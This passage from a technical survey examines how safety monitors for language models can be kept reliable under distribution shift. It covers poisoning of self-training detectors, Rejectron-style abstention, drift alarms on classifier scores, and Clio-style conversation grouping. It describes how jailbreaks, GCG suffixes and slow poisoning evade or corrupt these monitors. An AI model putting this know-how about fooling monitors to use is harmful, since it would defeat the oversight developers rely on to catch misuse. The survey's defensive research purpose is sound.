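Even in the last row, five of the 20 web attacks would get through. A developer who needs this much protection gives up most of the benefit of learning from the stream, and might do better to keep the overseer fixed and refresh the trusted set by hand. Wu and colleagues' blend of stored and batch statistics follows the same principle, but it gives no such limit because hostile images affected the batch statistics without first having to pass a test.

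Capping the size of each update slows an attack, which gives people time to notice it, but does not stop it. If the mean can move by at most 1% of a radius a day, an attacker who controls the stream can still move it by one radius in 100 days. A cap on the total distance from the last tested version does limit the damage, but a legitimate change larger than the cap then requires a person's approval.

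Robust statistics work as long as honest cases are in the majority. If an attacker puts all the hostile cases on one side of a bell curve, a share of 5% moves the median by 0.07 standard deviations, 20% by 0.32 and 40% by 0.97. Making the hostile cases more extreme would move an ordinary mean further, but not the median. The protection ends at 50%, and beyond that a robust method may discard the honest cases as outliers. Robust statistics are therefore a reasonable defence against a few hostile users but a poor one for a monitor that learns from a single system. They can also suppress a small honest group, such as the nurses.

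Before a new version goes into use, developers can test it on labeled examples kept out of the learning data. This would have caught the collapse of Tent, but an average score can miss a narrow attack. Wu and colleagues' quieter attack caused a fall of only two points, which is about the sampling error on 200 bad examples at a true positive rate of 90%. Developers therefore need separate tests for the kinds of misuse they most fear.

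Testing also takes time, which rules out methods that adapt to each batch before judging it. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably, and only then training the detector on it.

Most of the language-model safeguards described in published accounts from 2026, such as Sangfor's and Uber's, have people at this point in the process. Uber also limits the number of examples from any one source, which directly lowers the share of contaminated data unless the attacker can create many sources. These precautions are sensible, but the tests on image classifiers provide little evidence of how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

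If poisoning gets through anyway, restoring an earlier version is faster than waiting for clean data to repair the current one. But the developers have to know which version was still sound, and slow poisoning makes that hard to tell. They also have to remove the hostile cases from the stored training data, or the next retraining would repeat the damage. Restoring the overseer does not correct its past verdicts, so someone has to recheck the cases it accepted while it was compromised.

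## A learner that may abstain when the batch is unfamiliar

Attackers can poison an updating classifier because it learns what is normal or bad partly from the cases they send. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives unlabeled data a smaller role. Its learner uses only trusted labels to learn what counts as bad, and uses the unlabeled batch only to decide when to abstain. The paper proves that the learner makes few errors even if the whole batch is written by an attacker who knows the trusted data, the classifier and the learner's code. This result is the strongest theoretical argument for transductive oversight.

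The learner passes the cases it doesn't judge to a person or a slower check, often after the fact. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of an offensive-image detector that runs once a day. Staff can then inspect the images it abstains on and block them late.

### Why the learner needs both the batch and abstention

Suppose a monitor classifies each request by a single number, and a request is bad if its number falls in some unknown interval. Developers have 100,000 trusted requests, all of them good. The bad interval, if there is one, can't contain any of their numbers, so it must lie between two neighboring ones or beyond the outermost ones.

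A monitor that has to judge every request can't be safe, because the trusted labels don't show which gap, if any, is bad. If the monitor calls everything good, an attacker can send all their requests from the bad interval.

Abstention alone doesn't solve the problem if the monitor must choose in advance where to abstain. An attacker can concentrate its requests in any gap between trusted requests' numbers where the monitor still gives verdicts. If the monitor abstains in every gap, it also abstains on nearly every ordinary request, because a new request almost never has exactly the same number as a trusted one.

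A monitor that sees the batch before deciding can abstain on requests in any gap that contains more than 20 of them and call all the others good. The bad interval fits inside one gap, so the monitor misses at most 20 bad requests, however many the attacker sends. On an ordinary day, when 100,000 new requests come from the same source as the trusted ones, the chance that the monitor abstains at all is about 5%.

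If the trusted data include some bad requests, the monitor can avoid all errors by abstaining only in the two gaps between the outermost known bad requests and the nearest good ones.

The method works because a bulk attack puts many inputs in one place. The ten bad interactions a day in the running example would be too few to fill a gap, and the monitor could miss all ten without violating its guarantee.

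### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general problem PQ learning. The labeled cases come from a distribution $P$ and the unlabeled ones from a distribution $Q$, which may be completely different. A true rule $f$, from a family of rules known in advance, gives the right verdict on both. The learner produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of cases that it is willing to judge. Two quantities measure its performance:

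$$\mathrm{err}_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[h(x)\neq f(x)\ \text{and}\ x\in S\big], \qquad \mathrm{rej}_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}\big[x\notin S\big]$$

A PQ learner must limit both the share of new cases that it judges wrongly and the share of ordinary cases on which it abstains. The sum of the two must stay below a chosen $\varepsilon$ with high probability, for every $P$, every $Q$ and every true rule in the family.

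It may seem odd to limit abstention on $P$ when the learner will be judging cases from $Q$. But no learner can promise to abstain rarely on $Q$, because everything in the new traffic may be unfamiliar. The limit on $P$ still implies a limit on $Q$:

$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \le \mathrm{rej}_P + |P-Q|_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the share of one distribution that would have to be replaced to produce the other. If 3% of the traffic has changed in this sense and the learner abstains on 1% of ordinary cases, it abstains on at most 4% of the new traffic.

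### Rejectron on six points

The algorithm, Rejectron, works in four steps:

1. Fit a classifier $h$ to the labeled cases.
2. Search the family for a competing rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every labeled case but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining unlabeled cases as possible.
3. If $c$ disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, abstain wherever the two disagree.
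4. Repeat from step 2 until no competing rule disagrees on more than $\varepsilon$.

Ordinary training software can do the search. Developers build a training set with many copies of each labeled case, marked with $h$'s verdict, and one copy of each remaining unlabeled case, marked with the opposite verdict. The rule that fits this set best is the competitor. Developers include so many copies of each labeled case that disagreeing with $h$ on even one adds more errors than disagreeing with $h$ on the whole batch could remove.

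A small example uses the intervals again, with trusted good requests at 10, 20 and 30. The batch has six requests, at 12, 17, 22, 24, 27 and 35. Developers set $\varepsilon$ to one-sixth, which allows one error. The first classifier labels every request good.

| Round | Best competing rule | Requests in dispute | What Rejectron does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad from 21 to 28 | 22, 24, 27 | Abstains from 21 to 28 |
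| 2 | Bad from 11 to 18 | 12, 17 | Abstains from 11 to 18 |
| 3 | Bad from 34 to 36 | 35 | Stops, since one in six is within the limit |

Rejectron labels only the request at 35, which it calls good, and abstains on the rest. If that label is wrong, it is the one error the developers allowed. Rejectron abstains so often because three trusted requests leave wide gaps. More trusted data would narrow the gaps, so many ordinary requests would rarely fall into the same one.

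### What the guarantee is worth

The limit on errors has a short proof. The true rule agrees with $h$ on all the labeled cases, so it is always a possible competitor. If $h$ were wrong about more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on those cases, and Rejectron could not stop yet.

The limit on abstention depends on the trusted data. Rejectron never abstains on a labeled case, because every competitor agrees with $h$ there. Ordinary new cases come from the same source as the labeled ones, so a region defined by a few simple rules is unlikely to contain many of them if it contains no labeled cases.

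Suppose there are $n$ labeled and $n$ unlabeled cases, and $d$ is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way (two for intervals). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the batch that Rejectron judges wrongly and the share of ordinary cases on which it abstains are each at most

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

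With $d = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$ and 95% confidence, this is 5.9%. Rejectron could misjudge up to 5,900 interactions in a day's traffic and abstain on the same number of ordinary ones. Developers can lower one limit by raising the other, but lowering the error limit to 1% raises the abstention limit to about 35%. The guarantee is weaker for future cases from $Q$ outside the batch, with limits of about 20% for errors and 10% for abstention.

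These limits are far too loose for rare misuse. Reducing $\varepsilon^*$ to ten errors a day would take about 74 billion labeled cases, and the monitor could still miss all ten bad interactions in the running example.

For some families, a learner can make far fewer errors than the formula allows. For the intervals, the formula would allow about 2,700 errors instead of 20. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for other families no learner can keep errors and abstentions much below $\sqrt{d/n}$, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

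One way around this result is to change the goal. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge a fixed price $\alpha$ for each abstention and 1 for each error. Their method considers every rule that fits the labeled data and chooses the abstentions that minimize the worst total cost under any of them. If an attacker replaces a share $\nu$ of an ordinary batch, the average cost per case is at most

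$$\alpha\nu + \frac{2d\log_2 2n + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With the same $d$, $n$ and confidence, if each abstention counts as 0.1 of an error and 5% of the batch is replaced, this is 0.86%, or the equivalent of 860 errors. A learner that knew exactly which cases the attacker had replaced, and abstained on all of them, would still incur 500 of these. The other 360 are still far more than ten.

### Why hostile cases cannot change what counts as bad

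During its search, Rejectron deliberately gives hostile cases labels that contradict $h$. But it uses those labels only to find a competitor to $h$, and $h$ itself is trained only on the trusted data. In the weekly jailbreak loop, by contrast, the detector's verdict on a hostile prompt went into the training set for the next detector. Hostile data can at most turn one of Rejectron's verdicts into an abstention. A request that $h$ classifies as bad may go to a reviewer instead of being blocked, but no batch can make Rejectron classify it as good.

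An attacker can still cause abstentions on other people's requests, up to the share $\varepsilon^*$. This limit does not depend on how much of the traffic the attacker controls, unlike the limit on how far an attacker can move a running mean. Abstentions on the attacker's own requests have no limit. Someone who sends 20,000 strange requests could create 20,000 reviews, and if the operator copes by letting unreviewed requests through, the attack still succeeds.

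The protection also depends on developers not later retraining $h$ on the cases it judged with $h$'s own verdicts as labels, which would be self-training again. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof allows an attacker to add cases to the labeled data, but only with correct labels.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the method on handwritten letters. This version trains one model to tell the new batch from the training images, and abstains on images that look clearly new. The training data were 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters. Half of the hostile batch was ordinary letters. For the other half, the researchers found one image of each letter that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a barely visible change to one pixel. With a suitable threshold for abstaining, the method had a low error rate and abstained on few ordinary letters.

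SelectiveNet, an existing method that learns when to abstain without seeing the batch, had an error rate of 0.8% when the unfamiliar half consisted of capital letters, but 77% on the hostile batch. The 77% presumably covers only the hostile half, since SelectiveNet made almost no errors on ordinary letters. Any method that chooses in advance where to abstain has this weakness, because an attacker who finds a single error can repeat it. The experiment shows the effect clearly, but the attack favored a defense that examines the batch, because 3,000 near-copies of one image are about as easy to notice in a batch as an attack can be.

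### When the attacker can only make small changes

A learner does not need to abstain if the attacker has less freedom. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) assumes that the attacker starts from ordinary cases and can change each one only slightly, for example by replacing up to three words in a request. The learner sees the changed batch and has to judge every case in it.

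The method chooses a rule that fits the labeled cases and does not change its verdict on any case, labeled or unlabeled, when up to three words change. Each altered request is within three words of its original, so the rule must give both the same verdict, even though the learner never sees the original. The altered batch is therefore no harder to judge than the ordinary batch it was made from.

The error is at most about $d\log_2(2n)/n$, or 0.18% with the numbers above. The best bounds known at the time for judging each case alone required the amount of data to grow exponentially with $d$. But a guarantee this strong requires some rule in the family to stay correct under changes twice as large, which means six words in this example.

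The batch has more influence here than in Rejectron because it helps choose among rules that fit the trusted labels equally well, so it can affect the verdicts themselves. The guarantee holds only if the attacker's changes are small, so it doesn't cover a new jailbreak written from scratch.

### One fixed rule from a simple family

PQ learning assumes that the right verdict on a case never changes. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this suits some tasks, such as detecting images that are illegal because of what they show, as long as the law stays the same. The assumption fails for a monitor whose company rewrites its policy. The policy change would not cause Rejectron to abstain, because the requests themselves would look familiar.

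Real labels are also imperfect, since people disagree about borderline cases. If the best rule in the family is wrong on a share $\eta$ of both old and new cases, no learner can always keep the sum of errors and abstentions below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. With $\eta = 1\%$, this limit is 3.5%, but Rejectron's guarantee is much weaker and allows about 30% errors and 57% abstentions even with unlimited data.

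*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) improves on this for well-behaved training data. If developers let the learner abstain on 10% of ordinary cases, the new limit on errors is about 21% for the same imperfect rule. An overseer with a 1% error rate in testing could therefore have a far worse guarantee on new traffic, even with the option to abstain.

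The family of rules must also be simple. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097. With 100,000 labeled cases, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing, and lowering it to 5% would take about 90 million labeled cases. If developers first reduce the activations to 100 directions, the limit with 100,000 cases is 19%. A large neural network is an even worse choice because it may be flexible enough to agree with $h$ on every labeled case and contradict it on the entire batch, in which case Rejectron would abstain on everything.

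### How many cases a person would have to judge

Rejectron will probably abstain on the nurses' questions about drug doses, which is better than guessing. But if nurses send a tenth of the traffic, it could abstain 10,000 times a day, roughly ninety times the 109 flags that reviewers had before. Experts could label a few hundred of the questions and add them to the trusted data, which should remove most of the abstentions, but nurses would wait longer than everyone else until then.

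Goldwasser and colleagues warn about this kind of unequal treatment. If the training data underrepresent some group of users, they would prefer that developers collect better data or, in some cases, not use machine learning at all. They cite commercial systems that guess gender from photographs and make far more errors on people with dark skin. They say developers should not use PQ learning for such tasks.

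### Refusing the whole batch

A coarser approach is to judge either the whole batch or none of it. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) calls this TDS learning. The learner tests the labeled and unlabeled data to decide whether to accept the batch. Two conditions must each hold with high probability: if the learner accepts, its classifier has error at most $\varepsilon$ on the new distribution, and if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, the learner accepts.

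One of their algorithms computes the average of every feature and of every product of up to $k$ features, and refuses the batch if any average differs noticeably from its expected value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labeled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the verdict. When the averages match, a polynomial that fits the old data well must also fit the new data well. The guarantee still depends on a single rule being right in both settings, which is the same condition that $\lambda$ represents in the domain adaptation bound.

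Refusing a whole day's traffic is an extreme response for a monitor. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) note in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that earlier TDS algorithms could refuse a batch over a tiny change. An attacker could therefore disable the monitor with only a few odd requests. Their version accepts batches with moderate change, roughly as large as the error developers will tolerate.

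### The cost of the search

Rejectron's guarantee requires the search to find the best competitor in every round. Rejectron runs few rounds, at most 16 when $\varepsilon$ is 5.9%, but finding the best competitor exactly is computationally intractable even for some very simple families of rules. Developers would have to use an approximate search, as they do whenever they train a neural network. If that search missed a competitor, Rejectron would stop too early and judge cases it should have abstained on, and nothing in its output would reveal the mistake.

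Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan found the first efficient PQ learners for several basic families of rules by assuming something about the training data, such as that the features follow a bell curve. In May 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended this to rules that match any of several combinations of features, such as "mentions a pathogen and asks for quantities, or mentions a password and asks how to get around it". Their method searches the cases with the same verdict for a region that holds a far larger share of the batch than of the training data, abstains in that region, and repeats the search.

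"Efficient" has a loose meaning in this work. For a probe with 4,096 activations, the test that compares averages would have to compute about 12 trillion averages if it included products of up to four activations. The proofs also assume idealized distributions, and developers have no guarantee that a language model's activations follow them.

Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that TDS learning is computationally as hard as PQ learning when nothing is assumed about the training data. They show how to convert any TDS learner, which refuses whole batches, into a PQ learner, which abstains on individual cases. When the learner refuses a batch, it has distinguished that batch from the training data. The conversion uses these refusals to divide the possible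 cases into regions. It abstains in regions where new cases far outnumber training cases, and keeps the learner's classifiers for regions the learner accepts. Researchers already believed PQ learning to be intractable for linear classifiers, and if it is, TDS learning is intractable for them too.

The same work avoids this problem by using extra labels. If the learner may ask for the correct label of any point it chooses before it sees the batch, it can learn linear classifiers efficiently with no assumption about the training or test data. Developers can do something similar by writing new prompts and asking experts to label them. For a probe, however, the algorithm would choose activations, and there may be no readable prompt that produces them.

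### Knowing when to stop in a sequence of actions

An agent's work is a sequence of steps, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend Rejectron to this setting. Their learner, SeqRejectron, imitates an expert. It has complete demonstrations from a training environment, but from the new environment it has only the situations the expert passed through, without the expert's actions. It also builds a small committee of other policies that fit the demonstrations, and stops as soon as a member disagrees with its own policy about what to do. (For policies that choose actions partly at random, it stops when the accumulated disagreement is large enough.)

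They tested practical approximations of this on five simulated tasks, with 30 demonstrations each, and let the expert take over whenever the learner stopped. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the plain imitator and the expert these handovers closed in the changed environment. It also shows how often the learner stopped unnecessarily in the original environment.

| Task | Gap closed | Stopped in the original environment |
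|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% of episodes |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker, motors at 40% torque | 51% | 1.6% |

On the pendulum task, choosing the committee carefully made a large difference. At a stopping rate of 5%, a random committee closed 73% of the gap and SeqRejectron closed 99.8%. On the other four tasks, a random committee did about as well as SeqRejectron. On the walker task, training the committee to disagree on the unlabeled data mattered more, raising the share of the gap closed from 16% to 51%.

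The method helped much less when the change did not lead to unfamiliar situations. After a single shove at the start of an episode, the method closed none of the walker's gap, because the later situations resembled the training data. It could similarly fail to detect an agent that does harm through a series of ordinary-looking steps.

The unlabeled sequences are assumed to come from the expert, which is hard to meet in oversight because a monitor's logs come from the agent it is supposed to check. The theory also covers sequences from a different source, but the guarantee weakens as that source behaves less like the expert. There is also no limit on how often the learner stops in the new environment, so a large change could make it stop in nearly every episode.

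### No tests on language-model overseers

Nobody appears to have published a test of Rejectron or a similar method on an overseer for a language model. Work on abstention in language models tends to use other information. For example, *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a system that uses feedback on its earlier answers to learn when to say "I don't know", so it is supervised.

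The nearest practical tool is Detectron, which *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents as a practical PQ learner. Like Rejectron, it trains classifiers to agree with the existing one on familiar data and disagree with it on new data. If they disagree unusually easily, it reports a harmful shift. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends it because it needs little tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 new cases. However, it is mainly used to raise an alarm about a whole sample.

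A first test on the 2023 jailbreak data would take fairly little work. Researchers could train a probe on the first month's labels, reduce the activations to 100 directions and run Rejectron on each later week. They could then add a burst of the automatically generated GCG attacks, most of which the self-trained detector labeled good, and count how many attacks and how many ordinary prompts Rejectron passed to a person.

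## Watching for drift without updating the classifier

Rejectron uses an unlabeled batch to decide which cases to pass to a person. Developers can give the batch even less influence by using it only to raise an alarm. The classifier then stays as they tested it, so hostile traffic cannot change its verdicts. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such an alarm on four classifiers that score prompts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

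### Comparing recent scores with a frozen reference

The alarm needs only the classifier's scores. Software stores a reference set of scores from normal traffic and keeps a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores. For each possible cut-off $x$, let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $F_w(x)$ the same share for the window. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two at any cut-off:

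$$D = \sup_x \big|F_w(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\big|$$

Suppose 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 60% of the recent ones are. The gap at that cut-off is 0.30, so $D$, the largest gap at any cut-off, is at least 0.30. $D$ increases whether scores rise, fall or spread out relative to the reference.

Leong freezes the reference before monitoring starts. If the software kept adding recent traffic to it, a slow change would enter both the reference and the window, and the gap between them might never grow large enough to notice. An attacker could exploit this, just as they could exploit a running mean. But a lasting harmless change, such as the arrival of the nurses, can keep setting off the alarm until someone replaces the frozen reference.

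To choose the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest $D$ in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

### What set off the alarm

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one new kind: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, harmful passages placed in long texts, public jailbreaks, or harmful prompts with GCG suffixes. Combining these five kinds with four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 streams.

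The alarm went off at some point in all 800 streams. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the switch and a matching stream of harmless prompts set off no alarm, which happened in 694 streams (86.8%). With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The average for each combination of classifier and prompt type ranged from 24 prompts, for the small classifier DeBERTa on public jailbreaks, to 94, for Meta's Llama Guard on Singlish.

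These results provide little evidence about how the alarm would perform in real use, because the traffic switched in one step from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. The alarm goes off even when a classifier correctly gives the harmful prompts high scores. Leong states that the tests measure a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The software also cut the long texts to their first 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 prompts the classifiers received only harmless filler.

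False alarms would be a burden at scale. Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the harmless 500-prompt streams set off the alarm, depending on the classifier. The monitor in the running example handles 100,000 interactions a day, the equivalent of 200 such streams, so at the same rates it would have about 4 to 19 false alarms daily.

When Leong drew harmless prompts from a more varied mixture that included computer code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. Developers therefore have to set the threshold on traffic like their own, which they may not have until after release.

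### Why a few bad cases stay invisible

Suppose a share $s$ of the traffic in the window is new and bad, and the rest looks like the reference. Ignoring chance, the window's distribution is a mixture of the two, so

$$F_w - F_{\text{ref}} = (1-s)F_{\text{ref}} + sF_{\text{bad}} - F_{\text{ref}} = s\,(F_{\text{bad}} - F_{\text{ref}})$$

The difference in brackets is at most 1 in size, so the bad cases can raise $D$ to at most $s$, even with a perfect classifier.

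Chance also produces gaps. If two samples of $n$ scores come from the same source, $D$ exceeds $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ about one time in 20, by a standard approximation.

| Scores in each sample | Gap from chance alone, one time in 20 | Bad cases per 100,000 needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 19,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 1,900 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 600 |

In the running example, ten bad interactions among 100,000 can change $D$ by at most 0.0001. Each sample would need about 370 million scores, or ten years of traffic, for the gap due to chance to be that small.

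A sliding window makes the problem somewhat worse because software rechecks it after every case, and each check can raise a false alarm. In one of Leong's tests, the alarm threshold was 0.29 for a window and a reference of 100 scores each. The average delay was consistent with that threshold, since after 39.7 new prompts about 40% of the window was new. When a steady share of a simulated stream was bad, that share had to be 20% for the KS alarm to detect it in at least 80% of runs.

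Increasing the reference from 100 scores to 500 lowered the alarm threshold to 0.19. When the bad share rose gradually to 30%, the alarm then detected the rise in all ten test streams, compared with four before.

Other methods add up small deviations over many cases instead of using a single window. In Leong's simulation, two of them, CUSUM and EWMA, detected a bad share of 4% after about 930 cases. That share is still 400 times the base rate in the running example. The simulation also started each method at the moment the change began. On mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate was near 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

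For rare misuse, counting flags is more sensitive than the KS statistic. The running example's monitor flags about 109 interactions a day, and if only chance affects that number, its standard deviation is about 10. About 35 extra bad interactions, compared with the 600 in the table, could raise the count to 140, which would be a clear signal. The KS threshold has to allow for random variation across the whole range of scores, while the flag count depends only on the few scores at the top. But real traffic varies by more than chance, and a higher count can mean more misuse or more false positives. The count also leaves out every case the monitor misses.

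### Successful attacks look like normal traffic

Leong also built streams from 22 GCG prompts that had fooled DeBERTa. The alarm on DeBERTa's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. Attacks that fool the classifier get low scores, which the reference already contains, so an alarm based only on scores is least useful against the most effective attacks.

A second classifier gives some protection. The same prompts raised the scores of Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, and an alarm on those scores went off in 14 of 40 runs. Comparing DeBERTa's score with Llama Guard's on each prompt worked better. In a larger set of 49 attack prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, large disagreements with Llama Guard exposed 37, and large disagreements with Text-Moderation, another small classifier, exposed 46.

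This comparison, like active monitoring for jailbreaks, judges each prompt on its own and learns nothing from the stream. Leong set the threshold at a level that about 5% of ordinary prompts exceed, which would mean 5,000 flags a day to review in the running example. An attacker who can read both classifiers' weights can try to fool both. In a test on two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, such an attack got 6 of 13 prompts past both.

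### What happened when the system adapted

Once the alarm has gone off, it is tempting to let the system correct itself. Leong tried this with conformal prediction, a method that gives each case a set of plausible labels and abstains when the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither. It works in three steps:

1. For each of a few hundred labeled calibration cases, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label.
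2. Find the value that about 90% of these numbers do not exceed.
3. For a new case, include every label whose number is no higher than that value.

If new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time. This share, called the coverage, can fall sharply when the traffic changes.

The usual repair gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. The ideal weight is the density ratio

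$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Leong estimated it by training a simple model to tell old cases from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that each safety classifier computes to represent a prompt. The software limited every weight to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four safety classifiers, the repair stopped working without any error message. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred cases, so the simple model could separate old cases from new ones perfectly. It classified every calibration case as unlike the new traffic, so every weight fell to 0.1, which has the same effect as using no weights. The table shows coverage for the paraphrased prompts.

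| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Even the small gains that remained came at least partly from the formula, which gives the new case a fixed weight of 1, while the 300 calibration cases have a combined weight of only 30. To reach 90% of the total weight of 31, the method has to include 93% of the calibration cases, which loosens the threshold slightly whatever the new traffic looks like.

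Reducing the embeddings to their 32 most important directions prevented the collapse on public jailbreaks. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 directions the method collapsed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 it collapsed for both. Leong did not measure whether coverage also recovers under other kinds of shift.

The recovered coverage may be worth less than it seems. When a classifier favors the wrong label, the prediction set can include the right one only by including both, which counts as abstaining. A system that abstained on every case would have perfect coverage, and Leong did not measure how often the repaired system abstained. The test also violated the covariate shift assumption that reweighting depends on, because the calibration cases were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful.

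Developers can detect this failure without labels, unlike many of the failures in earlier sections. They can count how many weights have fallen to the minimum, or test the simple model on cases it was not trained on. In a control experiment, Leong randomly split one set of harmless prompts in half and trained the simple model to tell the halves apart using Text-Moderation's embeddings. It classified 94% of its training cases correctly, but its AUROC on held-out cases was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

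### Grouping conversations for people to read

A drift alarm gives investigators a number but little idea of what changed. Anthropic's Clio gives them descriptions to read. It groups similar conversations, and a model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics and report that it placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing.

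Besides the search-engine spam described earlier, Clio revealed many accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and a few reselling access to Claude. Staff investigated and removed them. Some of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio grouped them because it compares meaning. Anthropic also used Clio when staff did not know what misuse to expect, after releasing a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

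Clio can also reveal what a classifier misses. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where this rating and the safety classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. A score-based alarm would have missed this problem because nothing had changed. But the rating comes from another AI model, so any mistake that the model and the classifiers share would stay hidden.

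Grouping conversations can hide small patterns. If software divides 100,000 conversations into 1,000 groups, the average group has 100 members, so eight similar requests for help with a weapon may end up in a large group about chemistry homework. Staff are more likely to find such requests if they first select conversations on a relevant subject, as they did for the elections.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion system at Anthropic that usually examines one user at a time. A model summarizes each interaction, then summarizes the summaries and rates the potential harm, so that staff know which users to review. This can reveal a click farm, which defrauds advertisers through thousands of individually harmless clicks. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions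 did not specifically mention them. Staff judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that both systems, along with classifiers, helped investigators find and ban accounts, including some in an influence operation that served several clients.

When Clio is used for research, it protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of its summary of each conversation, and the software drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. The model then omits private details again when it describes each group, and a final check removes any description that still contains them. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin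 and colleagues explain that staff could not otherwise act against the accounts responsible. The privacy tests of the research version therefore provide little evidence about privacy when Clio is used for oversight.

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) nevertheless argue that layered protections of this kind can leak private information and that only formal guarantees suffice. Anthropic considers the danger remote. *Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee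 for a similar system by releasing only keywords that many conversations share.

Clio is poorly suited to detecting drift. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a new group may not reflect any change in the traffic. Clio's descriptions also tend to exaggerate, and can turn legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common a behavior is, and to use the groups to understand what each category contains.

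### Alarms that use some labels

The KS alarm detects change, but developers mainly want to know whether the classifier is making more mistakes. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, therefore combines a general measure of changes in wording with other measures, including an estimate of whether the classifier is missing more toxic comments. When labels are not yet available, it can use delayed reviews or disagreement between models.

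*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that raises an alarm only when a chosen measure of error has risen by a statistically significant amount, so new traffic that the classifier handles well does not trigger it. The test needs true labels for some cases, though they can arrive late. It limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often developers check it.

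A bet shows how such a guarantee is possible. Start with a wealth of 1, and after each labeled case update it by

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(e_t - \mu_0)\big)$$

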